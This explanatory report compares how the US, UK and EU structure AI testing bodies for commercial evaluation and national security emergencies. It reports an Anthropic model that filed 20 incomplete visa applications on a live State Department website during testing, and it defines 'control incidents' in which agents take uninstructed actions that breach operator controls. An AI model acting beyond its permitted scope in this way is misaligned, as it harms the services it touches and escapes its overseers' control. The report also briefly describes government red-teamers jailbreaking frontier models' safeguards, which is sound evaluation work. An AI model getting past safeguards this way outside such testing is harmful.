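# How to design AI safety bodies that serve both commercial deployment and national security emergencies

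## What are the two jobs, and why give them to one body?

An AI safety institute is a public technical organisation that tests advanced AI systems and reports what they can do and how they might cause harm. Several governments have founded one since 2023. Their names differ and keep changing, so "testing body" is a handier general term. These bodies mostly test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and sell access to them for uses such as writing, programming and research.

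A testing body's routine work is to evaluate these commercial models, advise their developers and write standards. Its emergency work is to assess and help contain urgent threats to national security that an AI system causes or enables. For example, governments may look to the same staff when a model helps intruders break into a power company's network. Both jobs need people who understand how frontier models behave. In most other respects they make different demands, so it is an open question whether one organisation should do both.

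### The first institutes

The idea came from Britain and, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Britain had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce by April of that year. In November it became the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced at a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

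Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, group these three together. All were government bodies built around technical staff, with a narrow remit, the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their central activity was evaluation, which supported their work on research, standards and cooperation with other governments and industry. The European Union's AI Office, which dates from the same period, also evaluates models, but Araujo and colleagues treat it separately because it also enforces a law.

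That list of functions doesn't include emergency response. The founders designed small expert bodies with few duties, and Araujo and colleagues credit much of the bodies' speed to that restraint. Adding emergency work now would change the original design.

The names have since moved towards security. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Washington's official term for AI has been "super intelligence", or SI, since September.

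### Routine work

Routine work centers on the pre-release evaluation, a test of a model's capabilities and safeguards before the developer offers it to customers. The developer gives the testers access to the model, and they set it tasks in areas such as biology and hacking and compare its scores with those of earlier models. They also try to get past its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, using tricks called jailbreaks. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes the American institute's first published example, from November 2024. The testers compared an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three other models, found it more capable in every area they measured, and got past its safeguards with jailbreaks that anyone could find online.

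British testers work in a similar way. The New York Times reported that in 2026 they got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. They pass such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

Developers take part by agreement. NIST, the standards institute in the US Commerce Department that houses the American testing body, reported more than 40 US evaluations in May 2026, some of them on unreleased models (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Testers have little time. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a voluntary review that gives the government 30 days with a new model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). UK AISI published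 its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, though testing may have begun before the announcement.

The public sees only part of the results. According to techUK (2024), a British trade association, the AI Security Institute would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or security-sensitive details. It did not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". By October 2024 the institute had reported results for four large language models. In December 2025 it published its first public overview of the whole field, which drew on two years of tests and is introduced in the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

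### Emergency work

Product launches set the timetable for routine work, while an emergency begins with an event, and the first task is often to establish what happened. In October 2026 CAISSI joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in publishing voluntary guidance on one type of event, the "SI control incident". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the term covers cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's controls. The agencies want operators to report such incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. Any legal duty to report a cyber incident to CISA still applies.

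That definition leaves out a large part of emergency work. If a criminal group or a foreign state used an obedient model to attack hospitals, there would be no control incident, but the government would still need to know quickly which model was used and how much it had helped.

| | Routine work | Emergency work |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A developer, under an agreement; a ministry that wants a standard | A head of government's staff, a security agency, or a developer with an incident to report |
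| Time allowed | Days or weeks for a model, months or years for a standard | Hours or days for a first answer |
| Who sees the result | The developer, government testers and, in part, the public | Officials who can act and the people defending the affected systems |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets and test methods, with some classified testing | The same, plus intelligence about attackers and victims |
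| Success | Developers fix faults before release, and others can repeat the measurement | The threat stops or shrinks before it does serious damage |

The hardest difference is the standard of proof, which the last row doesn't make obvious. A routine evaluator who doubts a result can rerun the test next week, but an emergency adviser has to give a best estimate by the evening and say how likely it is to be wrong. Someone can be a good scientist without being good at such quick estimates, or good at them but careless as a scientist.

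### Classified information and security clearance

Classified information is material that a government has formally marked for protection because its disclosure would harm national security. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose disclosure would cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage. Staff may only keep and discuss the material in approved rooms and on approved networks. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see material up to a given level. The person must also need the particular information for their job. Investigations can take months, and governments seldom clear foreign citizens, which makes hiring harder in a field that recruits across borders.

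Trade secrets are separate from classified information. Contracts and commercial law protect them, and a testing body will usually hold many that are not classified. A test can involve both kinds of secret. A realistic test of whether a model could help to build a biological weapon has to contain accurate knowledge about biological weapons, so the questions may be more sensitive than the answers. NIST's agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments. Executive Order 14409 goes further and classifies the benchmark itself, along with the process that determines whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer without cleared staff may therefore learn its result without seeing the test.

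### One capability, two uses

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended. Companies pay well for tools that find such mistakes so they can fix them, and intruders want to find the same mistakes. The work of finding them is identical in both cases, so a test of how well a model does it cannot show whether the skill is good or bad. *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024) is the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank. In it, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, agreed with her interviewer that tools which help programmers could also lower the skill an attacker needs, and gave that as the reason for speaking of "dual-use" models.

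Anthropic ran into this in 2026. CNA's *Why the US government shut down Anthropic’s latest Claude AI model* reports that in April the company called Mythos too good at hacking to release immediately, and gave it to a handful of organisations so they could patch weaknesses in essential systems. In June it released two successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later it suspended access to both, after a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using them.

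The government gave no public reason at the time. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* quotes Anthropic's account, which was that officials had learned of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, that rival models could find them too, and that defenders use this capability every day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its account identifies the factual question on which the decision should have depended, which is whether the model gave attackers anything new. A testing body that already held results for Fable 5 and its rivals could have begun answering that question within hours.

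### The case for one body

That head start is the best argument for combining the jobs. Routine evaluation produces a baseline for each model, covering what it could do at release, which safeguards failed, and how it compared with its competitors. In an emergency, the same testers can look for changes from that baseline. A separate emergency team would first have to read the records, which leave out much of what the testers remember from attacking the model.

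The baseline has limits. The New York Times notes that UK AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train their models, so they know only how the models behave. American testing is voluntary, so there may be no baseline at all for the models of a developer that declines to take part, a gap the Congressional Research Service also points out.

Experts are scarce too. UK AISI has roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Apart from senior leaders, they can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions to join. The American body receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If two organisations competed for the same few people on such terms, at least one would probably end up with a weak team.

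Both jobs also depend on relations with developers. NIST says developers frequently give its testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, which a company would share with very few outsiders. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access to Mythos for safety testing. This kind of access depends on people who have dealt with each other before, and an emergency is a bad time to start building those relationships. The American body can also call on specialists elsewhere in government through the standing TRAINS Taskforce, so some of the network needed in an emergency already exists.

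### The case for two

But giving both jobs to one body creates a problem of loyalty. A developer that volunteers for testing expects help in making its product safer. A security agency serves the state, and it may prefer to keep a newly found vulnerability secret so it can use it against an adversary. The Congressional Research Service says the review under Executive Order 14409 gives agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses. A company that hands a model without safeguards to a joint body cannot easily tell which purpose it is serving. Political loyalty is a further concern. ABC News reported in November 2026 that officials at CAISSI, which had stopped publishing its research, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that findings might be softened, while others expected the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

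The two jobs also need different levels of secrecy. Measurement improves when outsiders can criticise it, and standards are of little use to companies that aren't allowed to read them. Intelligence about a live attack, however, has to stay within a small circle. When one body handles both, staff have good reason to apply the stricter rule to everything, because publishing too much could lose them their clearances. The Congressional Research Service also warns that malicious actors may target federal systems that hold both sensitive model details and cyber-threat data.

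The third objection is that crises will push routine work aside. Suppose a body of 100 people sends 30 of them to an emergency for two months. Developers will keep releasing models, and the baselines that justified combining the two jobs will go out of date. This example is hypothetical, and extra staff would reduce the problem, but a body of a few dozen people probably could not avoid it. In quiet years, routine work can push aside emergency exercises instead, because the next launch seems more urgent than preparing for an emergency that may never come.

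A joint body may also have to judge its own mistakes. If its evaluators miss a dangerous capability that later causes harm, the same office will have to explain how the harm happened. Araujo and colleagues observe that some overlap between institutions can provide an extra line of defence. A second team with no stake in the original evaluation is a good example.

### Four possible designs

The choice is wider than one body or two, because the links between organisations matter as much as their number.

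A **civilian body with links to security agencies** is part of an ordinary ministry, borrows specialists with security clearance and receives intelligence by agreement. CAISSI and UK AISI broadly follow this pattern. Developers find such a body relatively easy to work with. But in an emergency, it depends on other agencies for secret information and for any power to act.

In the reverse arrangement, **a security agency also tests commercial models**. It already has the cleared staff, secure rooms and intelligence. Executive Order 14409 moved the United States partly this way by putting the NSA in charge of the classified benchmark. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls this a significant choice that puts an intelligence agency in the lead. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, although most of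 the system is voluntary. This arrangement is less open, and the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so biology and other dangers are left to other bodies.

An **independent statutory agency** would be created by law and have its own leadership and budget outside any ministry. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is roughly this kind of body. In 2025, Brookings proposed a halfway version in which Congress would make the AI institute permanent and pay for nonpartisan experts, but leave it inside NIST. A statute makes a body harder to close or redirect. However, it takes time to pass, and independence from ministers can limit the body's access to the intelligence it needs in an emergency.

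With **separate bodies joined by a coordinator**, civilian testers and security agencies keep their own jobs, while a small office assigns tasks, moves information and settles disputes. This protects both cultures but requires a handover in the middle of a crisis, and a coordinator without technical staff cannot check what either side reports. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October 2026 is a coordinator of sorts, working under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech news report, describes its task as coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, which is a much broader aim than handling emergencies.

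Governments can mix these designs, deliberately or by accident. By late 2026 the United States had a civilian testing body, a coordinator, and an intelligence agency with its own benchmark.

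## How do the United States, Britain and the European Union divide the work today?

At least four US government offices share the work of testing AI models and preparing for problems with them. Britain leaves most of the testing to one institute, which has partners in the security agencies. The European Union has given the work to a regulator, the AI Office, which has no national security role. American and British testers see unreleased models because developers agree to show them, whereas the AI Office can demand access and fine companies that refuse.

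### The American testing centre

CAISSI is part of NIST, which does not regulate companies. Its mandate comes from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, joint research and good practice in commercial AI. Because CAISSI has no founding statute, a later secretary could withdraw that role just as easily.

The centre gets access to unreleased models through agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to NIST, the agreements cover assessment both before and after release. Assessment after release matters most for emergency work, because an emergency will often involve a model that customers already use. NIST hopes that test results will lead to "voluntary product improvements", and it claims no right to delay or block a release.

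It is not entirely clear which agreements the government renegotiated in May. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* describes a renegotiated deal with those three companies. NIST says the new agreements build on "previously announced partnerships" that the government has renegotiated, presumably those with Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, all five developers now work under terms that follow Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service found that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and it is unclear whether the current ones do.

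The centre can test some models without any agreement. Before May it had examined DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and Nextgov/FCW reports that it found the model weaker in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Testing such models is useful in an emergency because an attacker may well prefer a model that runs on his own computers, where no company can watch him or cut him off.

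The centre works with the security agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which it convenes, and through testing in classified settings. Its ties to the White House have also grown since the spring. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier, and a White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The informal reporting line that ABC News described in November is looser, and both accounts rest on unnamed officials. The centre is still formally part of Commerce, and according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center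 for AI Safety* (2026), the head of NIST was acting as its director.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, four weeks after NIST announced the new agreements. The order does not mention the testing centre. Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks, and the rules for frontier models are in Section 3.

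Section 3 gives the work jointly to three officials: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days to produce the classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. They had to consult several colleagues, including the Commerce Secretary acting through the director of NIST. This consultation is the testing centre's only formal way to take part in the process, and it depends on NIST, its parent institute, to represent it.

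Under the order, the NSA's director decides what counts as a "covered frontier model". He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. He is not required to consult NIST, which has a say in building the benchmark.

The text doesn't specify which official decides whether a particular model crosses the threshold for cyber capabilities. Read strictly, it has the NSA's director set the threshold, while a separate clause has developers "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model crosses it. The distinction may matter little in practice, because the NSA also helps to build the test, and the test and threshold together largely determine the result.

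For a developer that chooses to take part, the path looks like this:

1. While the model is still in development, the developer asks the government whether it is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect trade secrets and guard against theft by insiders.
3. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it has chosen together with the government, so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
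4. The developer releases the model to everyone else on a date of its own choosing.

Under the order, the government's access to companies' models runs for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner itself, and the first one. The public gets access last, so the government may have a model for much longer than 30 days before ordinary customers do. It may also get much less than 30 days, because the order sets a maximum but no minimum. Many accounts of the order don't distinguish release to trusted partners from release to the public. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, for example, describes companies submitting their most powerful models 30 days before releasing them, which most readers would take to mean public release.

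The order does not define trusted partners, but Section 2 calls for CISA to help certain organisations, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered models where appropriate. Anthropic had applied the same idea to Mythos in April. In this respect the framework does serve both jobs, because it gives a commercial product a route to market and gives likely victims a head start.

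Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. A developer can therefore decline to take part. It can also take part, learn that the government thinks its model is dangerous, and release the model anyway. This is hard to reconcile with Breaking Defense's report that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight. The text supports only the narrower claim that a developer who wants to influence the threshold has to deal with the NSA.

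But the disclaimer covers only Section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have under other laws, so the order leaves the government's power to stop a release unchanged. Later in June, the administration used a separate directive to restrict access to two Anthropic models.

Nothing in Section 3 deals with an emergency already under way. The closest provision, in Section 2, directs the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and distribute patches. Companies join voluntarily. It would be valuable if a model were finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them, but it would do nothing about the model itself. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal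 2027 funding to run it.

Three days after the order, Trump issued the related National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's AI Security Center to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. It also directs the security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. These agencies are therefore becoming large customers of the companies whose models they assess.

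### The framework since August

The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was ready. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework met its 1 August deadline but that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the metrics and starting date were also secret.

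According to Semafor, officials discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. People familiar with the matter told Politico that it would apply only to top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported at the end of August that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. The NSA seems to want access to "all" models, which implies that it did not have it yet. CNA's October report says CAISSI also has a role in the framework, although the order does not mention it, but does not explain that role.

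Outsiders cannot tell how many models have gone through the process, or whether the NSA has found any of them to be covered. Safety advocates have criticised this secrecy, and Semafor's columnist compared it unfavourably with the open testing of medicines and cars, though he thought there was not yet much to hide. In his view, nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and the framework's real use is to give the government early notice of what is coming. If he is right, the framework suits emergency work better than routine work, because officials learn what attackers may soon be able to do, but other developers and their customers get no standard they can read and apply.

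### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names its four leaders, who report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator
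- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring

None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's civilian testers work. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also makes the vice president and defence secretary members and lists former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as an outside participant.

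The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the risks of AI and the possible harm from too much regulation. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the 120 days began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the leaders commissioned a separate study from the president's council of science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and how developers keep control of their models and answer for them.

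Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the White House accord. The accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary promises about internal controls and audits.

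The task force's leaders have spoken as though they could give orders. Their first case was an Anthropic model that, during testing, filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The task force responded by telling developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Its leaders added that they would not tolerate delay. Clayton said in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) that Americans wanted to know the government was "requiring" companies to deal with any harm they caused.

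It is hard to find a legal power behind these words. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The charter reportedly proposes to examine whether companies should have a legal duty to report breaches and hacking, which suggests that they have no general duty to do so now. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who welcomed Clayton's appointment, complained in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody knew what authority the new role carried, or whether it would extend to reviewing the most advanced models. For now the Force relies on political pressure and on powers that its members' agencies already had.

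The Justice Department has powers of compulsion, and on 5 November it announced its own AI task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the group will coordinate criminal and civil cases, advise on enforcement priorities and act as the department's contact with Clayton's Force. The FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on it. Prosecutors can punish people who misuse a model, and the threat of prosecution may deter others, but a criminal case usually begins after the damage is done and takes months or years.

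*What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that voluntary promises like those in the accord can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December. In CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House says each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls are to follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

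The two schemes share only some of their companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI but was not at the December meeting. Meta and Nvidia attended the meeting but are not among the five developers with announced agreements. An official who wanted to know what a company had promised would have to check both lists, and the company might also have joined the NSA's framework, whose membership is secret.

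The Force does not appear to have published a report by early December. Its known output by then was its charter, its warnings to companies, the commission to the science advisers and the dates attached to the accord.

### Britain

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff are civil servants who answer to the science minister. No statute created the institute or defines its powers. In July 2024 the government told Parliament it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed.

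CEPA, a Washington think tank, says the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or the rest of government. The institute works through agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models. As an example of the institute's influence, CEPA cites GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. The testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and CEPA reports that all were fixed before release. A Google Public Policy Fellow wrote the account, which is favourable and gives no detail on the fixes. Still, it fits the general pattern of developers acting on British findings because they are useful to them.

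Other organisations handle the security side of the British arrangement. The National Cyber Security Centre leads the technical response to serious cyber attacks and advises companies on preventing them. It is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which has had a statutory basis since 1994. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, has expertise in chemical and biological weapons. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, they said it would work with the laboratory on the risks from frontier models and draw on the cyber centre's expertise. They also gave it a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. All these bodies were already working together in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership with universities that the government launched in November 2024.

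Under this division, if an attack involved a frontier model, the cyber centre would lead the defence of the victims and the institute would advise it on what the model could do. This is simpler for developers than the American arrangement, because they deal with a single testing body and do not have to work out which of several offices represents the government. But it depends on developers' cooperation. If a developer refused to hand over or withdraw a model, the institute could only refer the matter to ministers, who would have to find a power in a law written for another purpose.

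Britain also depends on its allies. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government was "very robust", and that it drew on Britain's membership of Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing network with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He could imagine sharing a warning even with China if a model might help someone build a biological weapon.

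The institute keeps some of its test methods confidential, techUK reported, but CEPA praises it for publishing on an open platform called Inspect. Inspect is software that anybody can use to run evaluations, and the institute can publish it without publishing the questions it asks a model about pathogens.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Office has more legal power over developers than either of the other two bodies, but a much smaller role in national security. It is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it enforces part of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply.

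The strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Unlike the American threshold under Executive Order 14409, the European one is public, so a developer can work out for itself whether it has crossed it. However, computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, whereas the American benchmark directly measures at least one dangerous capability.

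Acting for the Commission, the AI Office can use four powers against a developer of a general-purpose model:

- **Information.** Under Article 91 it can demand documents and explanations.
- **Access.** Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can do this when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk.
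- **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93 it can ask the developer to comply with the law, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Fines.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or ignoring a request for measures.

A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt the Commission to use these powers. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model the Commission has not yet classified meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give reasons and describe the facts. After informing a board of member-state representatives, the Commission may use its powers but does not have to. The panel gives outside scientists a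 formal way to raise an alarm, which neither Executive Order 14409 nor the published British arrangement provides. However, it has no intelligence service behind it and relies on what its members can learn as scientists.

Under Article 2, the Act does not affect the member states' responsibility for national security, and it does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act still covers a commercial model that an army also buys. Its definition of systemic risk includes effects on public security, so the AI Office can order changes to a model that gives too much help to hackers or bomb-makers. But the Office has no mandate to find the attackers, defend the victims or handle intelligence about either, and those jobs stay with the 27 national governments.

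France shows how a member state can fill the gap. In January 2025 it set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, and put it under the joint direction of the economy ministry and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, an office that serves the prime minister. The institute links existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and a public laboratory for measurement and testing. A dangerous model sold in France could therefore concern both the AI Office, as a product on the European market, and INESIA, as a matter of national security, but only the AI Office could fine the developer or require it to withdraw the model.

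The European powers were only a few months old in late 2026, so there was little evidence of how they worked in practice. They were also designed for supervising a market, where a regulator gathers evidence and hears from the company before acting. A government that wanted one body for both jobs could copy the AI Office's right of access, but it would have to add the security links and a faster procedure.

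### Where each arrangement fits

None of these arrangements exactly fits any one of the four designs. The AI Office, for instance, has a statutory basis, as an independent agency would, but it is not independent.

| Arrangement | Parent and legal basis | What it can compel | Closest design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Commerce Department; the secretary's directives and agreements with developers | Nothing | Civilian body with links to security agencies |
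| NSA under Executive Order 14409 | Department of War; a presidential order | Nothing under the order, though it sets the threshold for covered models | Security agency that also tests commercial models |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president and his chief of staff; a charter | Nothing of its own so far | Separate bodies joined by a coordinator |
| UK AISI | Science ministry; no statute | Nothing | Civilian body with links to security agencies |
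| EU AI Office | European Commission; the AI Act | Information, access to models, corrective measures and fines | Statutory agency in part, but inside the Commission and without a security job |

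## What staff, equipment and training can the two jobs share?

A testing body can use nearly all of its equipment, and most of what its staff know, for both routine and emergency work. Staff time is harder to share, because someone reviewing a new model for its developer can't spend the same week responding to an attack. A small body therefore has to decide in advance whom it can borrow, whom it should train and which work it will drop.

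### Evaluators

Running a set of test questions on a model is fairly easy, and software can do most of it. Setting up the model and interpreting its results are harder, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that costed the American testing centre's duties in 2026. Evaluators experiment with the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and make repeated attempts, because a model often does much better with a good setup. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to find out whether it really solved a problem, got the answer by trying everything, or failed because the question was faulty.

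The skills used in routine evaluation transfer directly to emergencies. If investigators recover the logs of a model that an intruder used, an evaluator who reads such logs every week is well placed to tell them whether the model or the intruder did the difficult part of the intrusion.

Working conditions differ between the two jobs. In a routine review, the developer supplies the model and answers questions about it. In an emergency, evaluators may have only part of a log and not know which version of the model produced it. One kind of routine test comes close to these conditions, the "rapid-fire" evaluation of new Chinese models that NIST (2026) lists in slides for its advisory committee. The testers presumably get no help from the developer and have to work quickly with whatever they can download.

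Pay is one reason evaluators are scarce. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, points out that testing a frontier model takes the same skills that companies pay for to build one. The best-paid evaluation job in NIST's fiscal 2025 budget had a salary of $164,000, while OpenAI was offering $200,000 to $370,000, plus shares, for a job on its own evaluation team.

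### Specialists with security clearances

Only someone who knows how to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon can judge whether a model's instructions for making one would work. Testing a model's hacking ability depends less on such expertise, because the tester can let the model try. IFP expects the American centre to build its tests for weapons of mass destruction with the Homeland Security and Energy departments, which already employ the experts.

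A specialist's judgement and security clearance are equally useful in both jobs. A biologist who has spent a year checking models' answers about pathogens will also know which mistakes models tend to make, something few biologists know.

But specialists in different fields can't replace one another. A body with 12 cleared experts may still have only one who understands nerve agents. Clearances don't always carry over either. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons design, and the Energy Department grants separate clearances for it, so a Pentagon expert may need further approval before helping test an AI model for nuclear risks.

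Cyber specialists are the easiest to share because their two jobs are so alike. Biologists need more preparation, because someone who is good at writing test questions about pathogens may never have worked with the police or a hospital during an outbreak, and an emergency would require working with both.

### Test suites

A test suite is a collection of tasks with a method for scoring the answers. Once a testing body has built a suite that measures hacking ability, it can run the suite on any model, including one that investigators found on a suspect's computer. IFP argues that such tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so a body can hire most of its engineers early and move them to other work later.

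Egan and colleagues describe a test of doctoral-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored 36% in 2023. A year later OpenAI's o1 scored 77%, better than human experts, and GPT-5 reached 85% in 2025. Once every new model does well on a test, the test can no longer show which of them gave an attacker something new. Testing bodies will have to keep writing harder questions and keep them private so that models can't learn the answers in training. NIST seems to be moving this way. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported in July that the platform would grade models on exclusive data.

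The larger difficulty in an emergency is that a test suite measures general ability, while officials need to answer a specific question, such as whether a model could break into one make of water pump controller. A testing body cannot write a test for every device in advance, but it can keep simulated networks, scoring software and a list of people who own the equipment ready, and use them to put together a test in a day or two.

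### Secure computing

Evaluators can test most models over a connection to the developer's own servers. For some tests they need the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and have to run the model on their own machines. This creates a security risk, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model themselves.

Evaluation doesn't require very many computers. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 to train one version of Llama 3.1. Tests that run many AI agents at once would need more chips than simple question-and-answer tests, so 128 may already be too few.

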